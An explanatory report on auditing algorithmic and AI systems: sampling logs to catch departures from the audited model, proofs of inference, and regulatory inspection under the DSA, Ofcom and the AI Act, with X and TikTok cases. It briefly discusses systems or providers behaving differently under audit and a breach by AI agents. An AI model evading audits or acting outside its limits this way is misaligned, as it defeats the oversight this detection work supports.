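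Access through an interface suits tests that the auditor can specify in advance. On-site access is better for open-ended investigation, because auditors often don't know which document they need until they have read another. But being on site does not guarantee much access. Three outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices in 2026 investigating a breach by its AI agents, but according to Goyal and colleagues, they could not query the main model involved.

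Both arrangements usually also depend on confidentiality duties. Financial auditors routinely see secrets that would move share prices, but their contracts forbid disclosure, and US law adds rules on independence and conflicts of interest. Casper and colleagues argue that a developer's own employees may be a greater risk than auditors, because competitors try to recruit them. This is a good answer to the claim that audits are uniquely dangerous, though an auditor who works for several developers may unintentionally carry know-how from one to another.

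A confidentiality agreement should list the protected material and leave the auditor free to publish conclusions. In the breach investigation, OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report, a term that could cover nearly everything the researchers learned on site. A regulator with statutory inspection powers does not have to accept such terms, but a hired auditor may have little choice.

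### Checking real decisions against the audited model

A system may behave differently under audit than in use, so an auditor needs evidence that the audited model is the one that makes real decisions.

The simplest check is to re-run decisions from the operator's log:

1. The operator records the inputs, the output, the time and the model version for every decision.
2. It seals the log with the method that Kroll and colleagues proposed for secret rules, and gives the auditor the resulting string, which would expose any later change.
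3. The auditor then picks entries at random. The operator must not know in advance which ones.
4. The auditor runs the inputs through the audited model and compares the outputs with the log.

Suppose 1% of the logged decisions depart from the audited model. Each random entry has a 99% chance of looking fine, so the chance that all 300 entries in a sample look fine is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. The chance of finding at least one departure is

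1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%.

The size of the log hardly matters, so 300 entries are enough for a lender with 100,000 decisions or ten million. Rarer departures need a larger sample. If only 0.1% of decisions depart, a sample of 300 has a 26% chance of including one, and the auditor needs about 3,000 entries for a 95% chance. As a rough rule, the sample size needed for a 95% chance is 3 divided by the departure rate the auditor wants to detect.

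A clean sample of 300 is therefore good evidence that fewer than 1% of decisions depart from the model, but among a million decisions that could still affect several thousand people. The departures may also fall on one group. If 1% of decisions depart and all of them concern recent immigrants, who make up 5% of applicants, a fifth of that group's decisions depart. A random sample of 15 decisions from that group would include at least one departure 96% of the time. Auditors should sample separately from any group they are worried about.

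The calculation assumes that the log is complete, because a decision that the operator never recorded can't appear in the sample. The auditor can test this by collecting refusal letters from applicants and checking that the refusals appear in the log, or by comparing the number of entries with an outside count, such as a credit bureau's record of the lender's enquiries. The logged inputs also have to be accurate. If the log gives the wrong income for an applicant, the model will reproduce the same wrong decision.

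For auditors with only black-box access, *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (2026) proposes mixing in check queries that let the auditor detect altered answers. If the operator alters a share *s* of all answers and cannot recognise the check queries, an auditor who uses *k* of them will detect the manipulation with probability 1 − (1 − *s*)*ᵏ*.

Language models complicate the comparison because, unlike a simple scoring model, they often give different results when re-run. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* explains why this happens even when the model always chooses the most probable next word. Suppose 2% of re-runs differ even when nothing is wrong. The auditor should then expect about six mismatches in 300 entries, and could easily mistake three more from genuine departures for chance. Logging the probabilities as well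 would help the operator show which mismatches are harmless, since most of those probably occur where two words were almost equally likely.

### Commitments and zero-knowledge proofs

An auditor needs the model to re-run decisions, but the operator may refuse to hand it over. A cryptographic commitment solves part of this problem. The operator seals the model's weights in the same way as the log and publishes the resulting string. When the operator updates the model, it has to publish a new string, so everyone can see that the old audit may no longer apply.

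A commitment alone doesn't show that the operator used the committed model for a particular decision, but a zero-knowledge proof can. Such a proof lets someone verify that a statement is true without learning the secrets behind it. Here, the statement is that the committed weights produce a given output from a given input. The operator generates the proof on its own computers, and anyone with the commitment, input, output and proof can check it.

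For years this was practical only for small models. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) cites one system, zkPyTorch, that took 150 seconds to prove each token (a word or piece of a word) from a model with 8 billion parameters. *Beyond Training* (2026), a September survey of governance tools for AI in use, found that none of the four vendors it examined offered such proofs. It judged that the method still needed research.

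The amount of computing that proofs require has fallen quickly since. In November, Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presented FlashProve, a prototype the company tested on Llama 4 Maverick, Meta's model with 400 billion parameters. Only about 17 billion of these are active for each token, which limits the computing needed. Pogorelec's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports that the commitment takes about 39 minutes to prepare and then covers roughly 16 million requests. Proving still takes about 72 times as much computing per chip as ordinary use of the model, and about 94 times at the heaviest load.

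*Sable* (Solberg, 2026) described a rival system the same month. It proved a 4,096-token sequence from a model with 32 billion parameters for 6.4 cents, and proving took 41 to 50 times as long as computing the tokens. Sable's proofs are not zero-knowledge, and Solberg estimates that about 20,000 of them would leak a closed model's weights, so the system is meant for models whose weights are already public.

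For comparison, *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured zkLLM, a 2024 system, on a model with 7 billion parameters.

| System | Parameters in the model | Time to prove | Size of proof | Time to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | 7 billion | 388 seconds for one run | 183 kB | 2.4 seconds |
| Sable | 32 billion | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens | 135 MiB | 19 seconds |
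| FlashProve | 400 billion, about 17 billion active | About 9 seconds per 1,024-token request, in large batches | 18.8 MB | 17 seconds |

The times come from different hardware, so they give only a rough idea of which system is faster.

A provider that proved every reply would need dozens of times as many chips, which no commercial service could afford. Proving a random sample is cheap. At FlashProve's speed of about 110 tokens per second, one high-end chip could prove 300 requests of 1,024 tokens each in about 47 minutes. With Sable, proving 300 sequences of 4,096 tokens would cost about $19. An auditor could therefore draw 300 entries from a sealed log and ask the operator to prove only those.

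However, FlashProve checks only one token per proof by default. Solberg notes that an optional setting checks every token of a stored reply, but by a looser standard. FlashProve and Sable both replace the model's usual arithmetic with whole-number arithmetic, because ordinary rounding can vary from run to run. This produces a slightly different model, whose most likely next token differs from the original's in 7 to 9% of positions for FlashProve and 14% for Sable. An operator has to serve the whole-number version to its users, or some honest replies will fail the check.

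Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, tries to avoid this by proving the ordinary arithmetic within a margin for rounding, and only for random pieces of each computation. If a share *σ* of the computation is bad, checking *k* random pieces reveals it with probability 1 − (1 − *σ*)*ᵏ*, as with the log. At the default settings, the guarantee applies only when at least half of the computation is bad. Lowering that threshold to a tenth means each proof takes about 6.6 times as much computation. Song's prototype took 450 seconds for a proof about a model with 0.6 billion parameters, which is far smaller than the models people normally use.

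These proofs, like proofs of procedural regularity, don't show that a model is fair or safe, so someone still has to examine the model. They also don't cover what the operator does with the output. A bank clerk might override the model's score, for example, or a platform might demote a post after the model has ranked it.

Researchers have designed proofs for that last case. *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (2024) describes a "censorship audit", which checks whether a platform ranked an item lower than its recommender's score implies. X could use a similar audit to show that it had not suppressed a particular post, without publishing its model. The paper's most demanding audit, which measured how changes to a recommender's inputs would affect its recommendations, cost $8,456. The paper compares this with an average of $13 million for the financial audit of a large American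 company. That comparison is too favorable, because a financial audit covers a whole company and this one answered one question about one model. But $8,456 is a small sum for a large platform, so cost alone would be a poor reason to refuse.

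## Giving regulators power to inspect

A hired auditor who can't get a document from the operator can do little more than note its absence in the report. A regulator with inspection powers can order the operator to hand it over and fine the operator for refusing. These powers give more access to a company than any other tool, but investigations that use them are slow. The European Commission has been investigating X's recommender system since December 2023 and has not reached a decision.

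### From preservation order to interim measure

The Commission's main powers over very large platforms are in Articles 67 to 72 of the DSA, and it can use most of them before it opens a formal investigation. The Act sets no order, but a careful investigator would probably go through these steps:

1. Order the platform to keep its records (Article 72). This comes first because platforms change their systems all the time. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2023/1201* (2023), the Commission decides what the platform must keep and for how long, and can extend the period.
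2. Request information (Article 67) from the platform or from anyone else who may know something, including its auditors. Article 40(1) separately gives the Commission, and the Digital Services Coordinator of the country where the platform is based, a right to the data they need to check compliance.
3. Have the platform explain the design, logic, functioning and testing of its algorithms (Article 40(3)).
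4. Test the system or visit the company. Article 72 lets the Commission demand access to databases and algorithms, and it can specify a technical interface, such as one that supplies data in real time. Under Article 69 its inspectors can enter offices, copy records, seal rooms and question staff.
5. Impose a temporary measure (Article 70) if there is preliminary evidence of a breach and an urgent risk of serious damage to users. This step does require formal proceedings.

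Under Article 40(2), officials may use the data they get under Article 40 only to monitor compliance, and they must take account of trade secrets and personal data.

The penalties for refusing vary a lot, as the text published by the Council of the EU shows:

| What the platform refuses to do | Maximum fine, as a share of annual turnover | Daily penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Answer a simple request for information (Article 67) | None, though a misleading answer can cost 1% | No |
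| Answer a request made by formal decision (Article 67) | 1% | Yes |
| Supply data or explain its algorithms (Article 40) | 6%, after a full finding of non-compliance | Only if it then ignores that finding |
| Admit inspectors (Article 69) | 1% | Yes |
| Keep records or open its algorithms (Article 72) | 1% | No |
| Obey a temporary measure (Article 70) | 6% | Yes |

The lack of a daily penalty for Article 72 is a weakness. Daily penalties can reach 5% of average daily turnover, and at that rate they exceed a single fine of 1% of annual turnover after 73 days, whatever the size of the company. Without them, a platform with something serious to hide could pay the fine and keep its algorithm closed. The Commission can avoid this problem by demanding the same access during an inspection under Article 69, where daily penalties apply.

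If a company blocks an inspection, national police can help the inspectors get in. Where national law requires a judge's permission, the judge can check that the Commission's decision is genuine and that the use of force isn't arbitrary or excessive. Only the EU's Court of Justice can review whether the inspection is necessary.

Inspectors can also get answers directly from staff, which written requests rarely produce. If an engineer answers a question without authority to speak for the company, the company can send a correction, but the original answer stays on file. Outside an inspection, the Commission can interview only people who agree to it. A visit is less useful for examining the model, since a platform's European office may not have the servers or the engineers who built the model.

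### The January 2025 measures on X

In January 2025 Elon Musk was openly supporting the far-right party AfD before Germany's election. According to the Oman Observer's *EU steps up probe into Musk's X, days ahead of Trump inauguration*, the Commission was assessing whether X's algorithms boosted a single narrative and hid other views. On 17 January it took three steps, which EUbusiness' *EU expands probe into X under Digital Services Act* describes:

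- It asked for internal documents on the recommender system and recent changes to it, by 15 February.
- It ordered X to keep, until the end of 2025, its internal documents about any later changes to how the recommender was built or worked.
- It requested access to some of X's commercial interfaces. Armangau (2025), in *European Commission seeks more information from X on algorithms*, reports that officials wanted to analyse how X moderated content and how accounts went viral.

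These measures complement each other. Suppose X changed its ranking on 1 March, and the Commission suspected that the change favoured one party's politicians. The documents would give the date and stated purpose of the change. The interfaces might show that views per post rose 40% for those politicians over the next month and 10% for everyone else. The politicians' posts would then be getting about 27% more views than if they had followed the general trend (1.40 / 1.10 ≈ 1.27). A scandal or a popular speech could still explain the difference. To rule that out, investigators would run the same posts through the old and new versions of the ranker, which is possible only if X has kept both.

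An order to keep "documents" may not be enough for that test, which requires the ranker's trained model, its settings and the data it received at the time. A good order would list all three. The order to X also came 13 months after the investigation opened and applied only to future changes, so only the request for documents covered X's earlier changes.

The measures have not yet led to a public finding. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, but for other breaches involving its paid "verified" badges, its advertising archive and its treatment of researchers. The preliminary findings on those breaches date from July 2024, six months before the January measures (Barnett, 2025).

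In January 2026, the Commission extended the retention order to the end of the year and applied it to Grok, X's AI chatbot. The same month, it broadened the recommender investigation and opened a new one into Grok (European Commission, *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026). The broader investigation includes X's switch to a Grok-based recommender, according to the Law Society Gazette's *X faces probe over Grok roll-out in EU*. In early December, Vergnolle's *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (2026) still described the Grok case as undecided.

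The documents from 2025 may prove to be important evidence, although X has replaced the recommender system they describe. The Commission can still fine X for how the old system worked, but an order to fix it would now be pointless.

French prosecutors running a separate criminal investigation also had trouble. In July 2025 X refused to give them its recommendation algorithm, partly because one of the proposed experts had campaigned for people to leave the platform. Police searched X's Paris office in February 2026. The Commission's rules require its experts to be independent of the platform, and it has to consider any contracts they had with the platform in the previous 24 months. The rules contain no similar test for experts who have campaigned against the company. Adding one would take little effort and would remove an easy excuse for refusing access.

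### Slow cases and small teams

Even the simpler part of the X case has taken years, although outsiders could see most of the faults without any inspection. The Commission opened it in December 2023, issued preliminary findings after seven months and imposed the fine after almost two years. In July 2026 it accepted X's plan to improve its advertising archive and researchers' access to data. X has six months to carry out the plan and must then submit an audit, according to EUbusiness' *Brussels accepts X plan to comply with EU's Digital Services Act* (2026). By then, more than three years will have passed since the case opened.

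Cases about how feeds work are no faster. The Commission took more than two years to reach preliminary findings on the allegedly addictive design of Instagram and Facebook, and almost three to reach them on the "rabbit holes" in TikTok's feed. *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* (Isola, 2026) describes the TikTok case.

The quickest case was about a feature that TikTok could easily give up. In April 2024 the Commission threatened to suspend a programme in TikTok Lite that rewarded people for watching videos. TikTok withdrew the programme in the EU within days, and its promise not to bring it back became binding in August, 105 days after the case opened. The Commission objected that TikTok had launched the programme without first assessing its risks, so the case did not require anyone to work out what an algorithm was doing.

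The Act gives the Commission no deadline for finishing a case. The Commission has five years from the end of the breach to impose a fine, but each request for information restarts that period, up to a limit of ten years.

Staffing is part of the problem. The European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency, which opened in Seville in April 2023 and planned to start with about 30 people, supplies technical expertise for the Commission's investigations. In early 2025 the Commission had around 150 people working on the DSA and wanted 200 by the end of that year. That would be roughly eight people, including lawyers and administrators, for each of about two dozen designated services. In France, several regulators share an equivalent technical unit, PEReN, which has had about 20 specialists.

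The platforms pay for the Commission's supervision, but each one's annual fee can't exceed 0.05% of its worldwide net income. A company that makes €1 billion in profit pays at most €500,000, and one that makes a loss pays nothing, however much work it causes the Commission. A cap based on turnover would let the Commission charge loss-making companies too, and would be harder to reduce through accounting.

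More staff would not necessarily make cases quick, because the Commission has to let a company see the evidence and respond, and its decisions have to hold up in court. Still, a technical team of this size probably can't closely study several feeds that thousands of engineers keep changing.

### Ofcom can choose the expert and send the bill

Under the UK's Online Safety Act of 2023, the communications regulator Ofcom can require a service to produce information that doesn't exist yet. For example, it can tell a platform to run its recommender on a test account that behaves like a 13-year-old's. Ofcom can watch the results remotely if it gives at least seven days' notice. That is long enough for a dishonest company to prepare a safer version of its system for the test, so Ofcom would be wise to compare the results with records of what real users saw.

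Ofcom can also commission a report from a "skilled person", an outside expert whom it appoints or approves. The platform must cooperate and pay, but it can't pick a friendly expert, which avoids the main problem with ordinary audits. The power also lets a regulator without its own machine-learning team investigate a complicated system. However, the supply of suitable experts is limited, and many of them work for the platforms or want to.

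Ofcom can require people to attend an interview during an investigation, whereas the European Commission needs their consent. A senior manager named by a company as responsible for an Ofcom information request can be prosecuted for failing to take reasonable steps to ensure an accurate answer. Ofcom can fine companies up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher.

None of this guarantees an answer from a company with no staff or property in Britain. In October 2025 Ofcom fined the American message board 4chan £20,000 for ignoring requests for information, plus £100 for each further day it failed to respond, up to 60 days. 4chan had already challenged Ofcom's authority in an American court.

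Ofcom also has far more services to watch. The National Audit Office reported in 2023 that Ofcom expected to regulate more than 100,000 of them and to spend £169 million on the new regime up to March 2025. It will never inspect more than a tiny fraction, so it has to rely on what happens to those few to deter most of the others.

### The AI Act puts data before source code

Article 74 of the EU's AI Act lets national authorities get full access to the developer's documentation for a high-risk system and to the data used to train, validate and test it, remotely if appropriate. They can get the source code only if they need it to check whether the system meets the Act's requirements and other tests and checks have failed to settle the matter.

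This order makes sense for machine learning because the source code reveals so little. A lender's training data, for example, may include the repayment records needed to judge whether its rule is justified. However, the article doesn't mention the model's trained weights. A developer could argue that they are not documentation, data or source code, and an authority that wants to examine them may have to dispute this.

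Authorities will have to wait before they can make much use of Article 74. The part of the Digital Omnibus that amends the AI Act came into force on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*. That was six days before most of the high-risk rules were due to apply. The new dates are:

- 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, for example in hiring, credit or education;
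- 2 August 2028 for systems built into products such as lifts or toys, as SCL's *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI* explains.

Article 74 is in a different chapter, which was due to apply from August 2026. But even if an authority can already ask for a lender's training data, the lender doesn't yet have to meet the requirements the authority would check it against. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that the Omnibus also gives a larger enforcement role to the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises general-purpose models.

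### China collects the description in advance

The Commission and Ofcom usually ask for details of an algorithm once they have a reason to. Since March 2022, China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, has required every company whose recommendation algorithms can influence public opinion or mobilise people to file such details within ten working days of launching the service. Later rules extended the duty to services that generate text, images and video. It would not normally cover a bank's credit model.

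The company files its name, the type of service, the type of algorithm, a self-assessment of the algorithm's risks and a text for publication. If the filing is complete, the regulator issues a number within 30 working days, and the company must display it. The filing instructions also require companies to say which datasets they trained the algorithm on and whether it uses biometric or other personal data, according to *What China's Algorithm Registry Reveals about AI Governance* (Matt Sheehan and Sharon Du, 2022).

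The public gets much less. The regulator keeps the self-assessment private, and a typical public entry gives a few paragraphs on what the algorithm is for and broadly how it works, about as general as the Article 27 statements that platforms publish in Europe.

Filing in advance means that when a complaint arrives, officials already know that the algorithm exists, who is responsible for it and what data it was trained on, whereas the Commission might spend its first months finding this out. But the filing is the company's own account, and a false one is hard to spot without an inspection. The rules allow inspections, and the regulator announced on-site checks during a campaign in 2022.

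The same rules require companies to promote "mainstream values", which in practice means views the Communist Party approves of. A government that knows in detail how a feed works can use that knowledge to protect users, or to press the company to hide criticism of the government.

### Keeping the evidence secret

Confidential inspection has several advantages. Article 84 of the DSA forbids officials and their experts to disclose professional secrets, so a company that has to show them its trained model can't claim that competitors will see it. Inspectors can also read material that no sensible law would make public, such as users' private data and the exact rules of a spam filter. Secrecy also protects companies that turn out to have done nothing wrong. If everything X handed over had to be made public, X would have fought each request in court, and the Commission would probably have less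 evidence now.

The objection is that outsiders cannot tell whether the regulator is doing its job. The January 2025 measures may have uncovered a serious breach that the Commission is still documenting, or nothing at all. The Commission may lack the staff to analyse what it received. Vergnolle notes that the US administration is pressing European regulators to scale back enforcement, so it is also reasonable to suspect that the Commission is holding back for political reasons. X's supporters can equally suspect that the Commission has no evidence and is keeping the case open to intimidate Musk.

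A second authority with access to the file can help. The Board for Digital Services, which brings together the national coordinators, concluded in June 2026 that X's plan on advertising and researcher data was insufficient, mainly because of its audit measures. A month later, the Commission accepted the plan after clarifying several points. The Commission may have been right, but because the disagreement is public, journalists and members of the European Parliament know what to ask about.

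The DSA already requires the Commission to publish the main content of its final decisions, including a decision to close a case because it found no breach. The Commission doesn't have to publish information requests or retention orders, although it chose to announce those it sent to X. It can therefore run a long investigation without publishing any account of what happened.

Legislators could require a short public log for each case, listing the date and subject of every formal request, the deadline, and whether the company answered in full. The log would reveal no trade secrets. Legislators could also require the regulator to issue preliminary findings within 18 months or publish its reasons for needing longer. Under such a rule, the Commission would have had to give the public an explanation of the recommender case by June 2025.

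## Requiring platforms to assess their risks and hire auditors

The European Commission can investigate only a few platforms at a time. The DSA therefore requires every very large platform to assess its own risks once a year and to pay an outside firm to check its compliance. Platforms have published two full rounds of the resulting reports and part of a third. Auditors catch faults they can count, such as late notices, but have established much less about whether a feed harms its users.

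### The yearly cycle

1. The platform assesses its systemic risks (Article 34). It must judge how severe and how probable each one is, and consider how its recommender system, content moderation, advertising and use of data affect it. It must also assess any new feature likely to have a critical impact on these risks before launching it.
2. It reduces the risks (Article 35). Its measures must be reasonable, proportionate and effective, and can include changing the design of the service or its algorithms.
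3. It hires an auditor (Article 37), who checks its compliance with all its main duties under the Act. The platform must give the auditor access to relevant data and premises.
4. If the auditor's opinion is anything less than fully positive, the platform has a month to write an implementation report. It can reject a recommendation if it gives reasons and describes any alternative measures it has taken.
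5. It publishes the risk assessment, its measures, the audit and the implementation report within three months of receiving the audit (Article 42). It may remove confidential information and details that could weaken security or harm users, but regulators get the full text and the reasons for each cut.

### How an auditor reaches an opinion

The Commission's 2024 audit rules require "reasonable assurance", a standard from financial auditing that means a high but not absolute level of confidence. The auditor has to consider the chance of a breach, the chance that the platform's controls miss it, and the chance that the audit tests miss it too. Financial auditors often multiply these probabilities. Suppose there is a 60% chance that a platform's software sends many notices late, and a 50% chance that the platform's checks would miss this. To keep the overall risk at 5%, the audit tests can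 have no more than a one in six chance of missing it, since 0.6 × 0.5 × 1/6 = 0.05.

The auditor also sets a materiality threshold, the amount of error that would change the conclusion. If the threshold for late notices is 5% and 30 of 200 randomly chosen notices were late, the error rate is 15% and the platform fails.

The rules provide for auditors to test algorithmic systems through measurements, experiments or other checks. An auditor could run artificial accounts, for example, or compare a feed before and after the platform introduced a safeguard. But it's hard to set a materiality threshold for a risk assessment, because nobody has defined what a 5% error in one would be. Tremau, an online safety company, warned before the first audits that there were few studies or indicators of a platform's effect on users' physical health. After the first round, Deloitte, one of the audit firms,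 reported that platforms had interpreted the Act's terms differently, so some benchmarks varied significantly.

The auditor can reach one of three conclusions on each duty. "Positive" means the platform complied, "positive with comments" means it complied but should improve something, and "negative" means it did not comply. An auditor who can't reach a conclusion must explain why.

A single negative conclusion is normally enough to make the overall opinion negative. Suppose an auditor checks 60 duties and the platform has a 6% chance of failing each one, independently of the others. The chance of at least one failure is

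1 − 0.94⁶⁰ ≈ 98%.

A platform can meet nearly all its duties and still get a negative overall opinion, so it is more useful to look at which duties it failed.

### What the audits found

KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) gives the most complete count of the first two rounds of audits. KPMG has an interest in the results because it audits TikTok.

| | 2024 round | 2025 round |
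|---|---|---|
| Services with a published audit | 19 | 23 |
| Negative overall | 16 | 19 |
| Positive with comments overall | 1 (Wikipedia) | 1 (Snapchat) |
| Positive overall | 0 | 1 (Stripchat) |
| No overall opinion | 2 | 2 (Facebook and Instagram) |
| Negative share of conclusions on individual duties | 11% | 6% |

Temu and the pornography site XNXX should also have had audits in the second round, but had published none by December 2025.

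The fall from 11% to 6% may mean that platforms are complying better, as KPMG suggests, or that auditors were more lenient. The figures also depend on how conclusions are counted. Wikipedia went from no negative conclusions to the highest share of any service, but its second audit contained one opinion per article of the Act, and KPMG counted that opinion once for every duty in the article.

In the 2025 round, auditors were much harder on a simple administrative duty than on the duties to assess and reduce risks:

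| Duty | Positive | Positive with comments | Negative | No conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tell people promptly what happened to content they reported (Article 16(5)) | 19% | 19% | 43% | 19% |
| Assess systemic risks (Article 34(1)) | 32% | 45% | 5% | 18% |
| Reduce those risks (Article 35(1)) | 30% | 43% | 9% | 17% |
| Describe the recommender's main parameters (Article 27(1)) | 70% | 30% | 0% | 0% |

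Auditors faulted platforms more for late notices than for poor risk management, more likely because late notices are easier to prove than because platforms manage risks better. Albert, in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*, read all 19 reports from the first round and found that auditors mostly looked only at procedure when judging the risk duties. They checked whether a platform had a documented process and had linked each risk to some measure. At least three of them recommended a clearer policy on when a new feature needs its own assessment, without asking whether the platform had already launched a feature that needed one.

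The results also depend on the auditor. EY, Deloitte and KPMG carried out 17 of the first 19 audits. Two other firms carried out the remaining two, and neither of their clients can be typical of the group.

| Service | Auditor | Risk duties, 2024 round | Overall opinion, 2025 round |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | FTI Consulting, then BDO | Negative on two duties | Negative |
| Facebook and Instagram | EY | No opinion | No opinion |
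| TikTok | KPMG | No opinion | Negative |
| AliExpress | KPMG, then another firm | No opinion | Negative |
| Snapchat | EY | No negative conclusions | Positive with comments |
| Pornhub | FTI Consulting | Not yet subject to audit | Negative |

X's overall audit opinion in 2025 is odd because its new auditor, BDO, gave it no negative conclusion on any single duty. According to KPMG, BDO based the overall opinion on the number of Commission investigations. EY responded to the same problem at Facebook and Instagram by giving no overall opinion.

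Some 2026 reports were still missing at the start of December. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) reports that FTI Consulting rated Pornhub non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year in a row. Pornhub had again refused to verify ages across its site, and FTI rejected its argument that doing so would drive people to less safe sites and threaten adults' privacy.

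The Commission has also preliminarily found Pornhub, XNXX, XVideos and Stripchat in breach, according to Sarah K's (2026) post for the Center for Countering Digital Hate, *What the first half of 2026 tells us about DSA enforcement*. The Commission criticised their risk assessments and their practice of letting visitors declare their own age. A few months earlier, Stripchat had been the only service with a fully positive audit.

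### TikTok rates its own feed

TikTok's 2025 risk assessment covers "rabbit holes", which the company calls "Concentrated Content". These occur when a feed shows someone more and more of a subject because they showed interest in it. Isola reports that the company accepts that its recommendations may narrow what people see, and that repeated viewing may harm their well-being even if every video complies with its rules.

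TikTok put the risk of rabbit holes into a broad category, "Online Engagement Risks", together with excessive use, social comparison and dangerous challenges. It rated the category's severity "Medium-High" and its probability "Likely", which gave an overall risk of Medium-High before mitigation and Medium after. The same ratings cover 13-year-olds and adults, so a reader can't tell whether rabbit holes are a bigger problem for one group than the other.

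The main safeguard is "dispersion", which is supposed to stop the feed from showing similar videos on certain themes in a row. TikTok does not say how many similar videos it allows, only that it adjusts the limit "based on the latest information". It supports the Medium rating by citing its removals of videos that broke its rules on suicide, self-harm and dangerous challenges.

Those figures don't measure dispersion, which deals with videos that TikTok permits, such as someone describing a strict diet. If a teenager sees fifty of these in an evening, TikTok could double its removals without changing that teenager's feed. Isola adds that TikTok measures its tools for users by how many people adopt them, rather than by what they do to the feed. Dispersion may still work well, but a reader of the assessment can't tell whether it does.

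In its 2026 report, TikTok also says it labelled 75.7 million videos as AI-generated in a year, about 70% of them automatically. As Scott and Jahangir point out, it is unclear whether those are all the AI-generated videos on the platform, so nobody can work out what share TikTok missed.

### The Commission's preliminary finding

On 6 November 2026 the Commission preliminarily found that TikTok had not properly assessed the rabbit-hole effect or taken effective measures against it. *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful 'rabbit holes'* (Martin, 2026) reports that officials obtained internal documents and data and analysed about 20,000 videos with the help of psychologists, psychiatrists and experts in system design. They deliberately chose videos that broke neither the law nor TikTok's rules.

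The Commission concluded that dispersion was ineffective, that refreshing the feed helped only briefly, and that tapping "not interested" stopped working after a while. It wants TikTok to give more weight to what users say they want and to stop relying on how long they watch. One official said the tests had not required the exact algorithm.

TikTok called the European Commission's findings "fundamentally inaccurate" and said it gives users "direct and intuitive control" (Chan, 2026, *EU says 'rabbit hole' video feeds on TikTok violate its digital rules*). Outsiders can't yet judge who is right because the Commission is keeping its test methods secret to stop platforms from gaming them. It could reasonably publish the results without the methods.

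The research on rabbit holes is also divided. McKay (2026), in *European Union Regulators Tell TikTok to Plug 'Rabbit Holes' or Else*, cites a University of Pennsylvania study of YouTube, which suggested that users' own preferences may matter more than the algorithm and that recommendations do not push people towards more extreme politics. The study did not cover subjects such as body image. Even if users' preferences matter more, TikTok would still have to assess the risk, because Article 34 requires platforms to consider whether a recommender's design influences it, and a feed can make an existing preoccupation worse.

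In September the Commission proposed the KIDS Act, which would forbid platforms from relying only on engagement signals, such as viewing time, when they recommend content to children. Officials told journalists that the TikTok investigation had directly inspired this rule. The rule would be easier to enforce than Article 35, since an inspector could check which signals the ranking uses without deciding whether a safeguard is effective.

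### Measuring a rabbit hole

A sufficient measurement would have to show how often people get long runs of similar videos, and how much the safeguards reduce this. TikTok could do it as follows:

1. **Label permitted videos by theme.** Use software to find videos about dieting, sadness and so on, have people check a random sample of the labels, and publish the error rate.
2. **Count what users see.** Set a limit in advance, for example 30 videos on one sensitive theme among any 100 in a row. Report the share of users who exceed it in a week and how long they stay above it, separately for adults and for minors.
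3. **Compare safeguards.** Randomly assign some adult accounts to weaker dispersion for a short time, or to several strengths of it, and see how the share changes.
4. **Follow up.** Check the feed a day, a week and a month after someone taps "not interested".
5. **Ask about well-being.** Survey people in each group, because seeing many similar videos does not by itself prove harm.

An average can hide a rabbit hole, where a platform shows a small group of users a large amount of one kind of content. Suppose two platforms each have 100,000 teenage users, who each watch 1,000 videos a week. On the first, every teenager sees 20 videos about dieting. On the second, 99,000 see 14 and the other 1,000 see 600. The average is about 20 on both platforms, but only the second has a rabbit hole. A random sample of uploaded videos wouldn't reveal it either, so the sample has to consist of what individual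 users saw. *Doing Audits Right?* (2025) discusses the strengths and weaknesses of several ways of sampling and analysing content for risk assessments and audits.

Suppose the third step shows that 1% of users exceed the limit with weak dispersion and 0.8% with full dispersion. The safeguard then spares a fifth of those affected, but 8,000 of every million users still exceed the limit. A regulator could usefully argue with TikTok about whether that is a Medium risk, which removal figures don't allow. By the formula for comparing two rates, the experiment would need about 35,000 users in each group, which TikTok could easily manage but most outside testers could not.

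TikTok has already had a comparison group. Martin reports that Bloomberg obtained an internal review showing that the company left about 10% of its users without changes meant to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects. One of them was Chase Nasca, a 16-year-old American who took his own life in 2022 after viewing a stream of videos about sadness and suicide. His case is a strong reason to exclude minors and anyone known to be vulnerable from such experiments, keep them short, and require an ethics committee's approval. But if TikTok already has results from that group, it should give them to the auditor and the Commission.

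### Fines and preliminary findings

The Commission has punished two companies for breaching the duties to assess and reduce risks. Its findings against Meta and TikTok are still preliminary, so both can contest them and may avoid a fine.

| Company | Date | Status | Main objection | Fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temu | First half of 2026 | Final | Its risk assessment relied on general information about online shopping | €200 million |
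| AliExpress | 20 July 2026 | Final | It did too little about unsafe and counterfeit goods | €550 million |
| Meta | July 2026 | Preliminary | Facebook and Instagram have allegedly addictive features, such as infinite scroll and autoplay | None so far |
| TikTok | 6 November 2026 | Preliminary | It did not properly assess or prevent rabbit holes | None so far |
| Meta | 3 December 2026 | Preliminary | It did not protect users from scam advertisements | None so far |

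The Temu decision is the most useful for anyone writing a risk assessment because it shows that a platform can't satisfy Article 34 by only describing its industry. Sarah K reports that the Commission faulted Temu for not examining its own service, including whether its recommender system promoted illegal products.

The AliExpress fine was the largest under the DSA when the Commission imposed it, and covered conduct until at least June 2025. The company had until 20 October 2026 to submit a plan for fixing the breach. AliExpress called the fine disproportionate and said it did not adequately reflect the company's improvements (Corder, 2026, *EU hits AliExpress with a record 550 million-euro fine*). The final decision came about 13 months after the preliminary one. At the same pace, TikTok would get its decision around December 2027.

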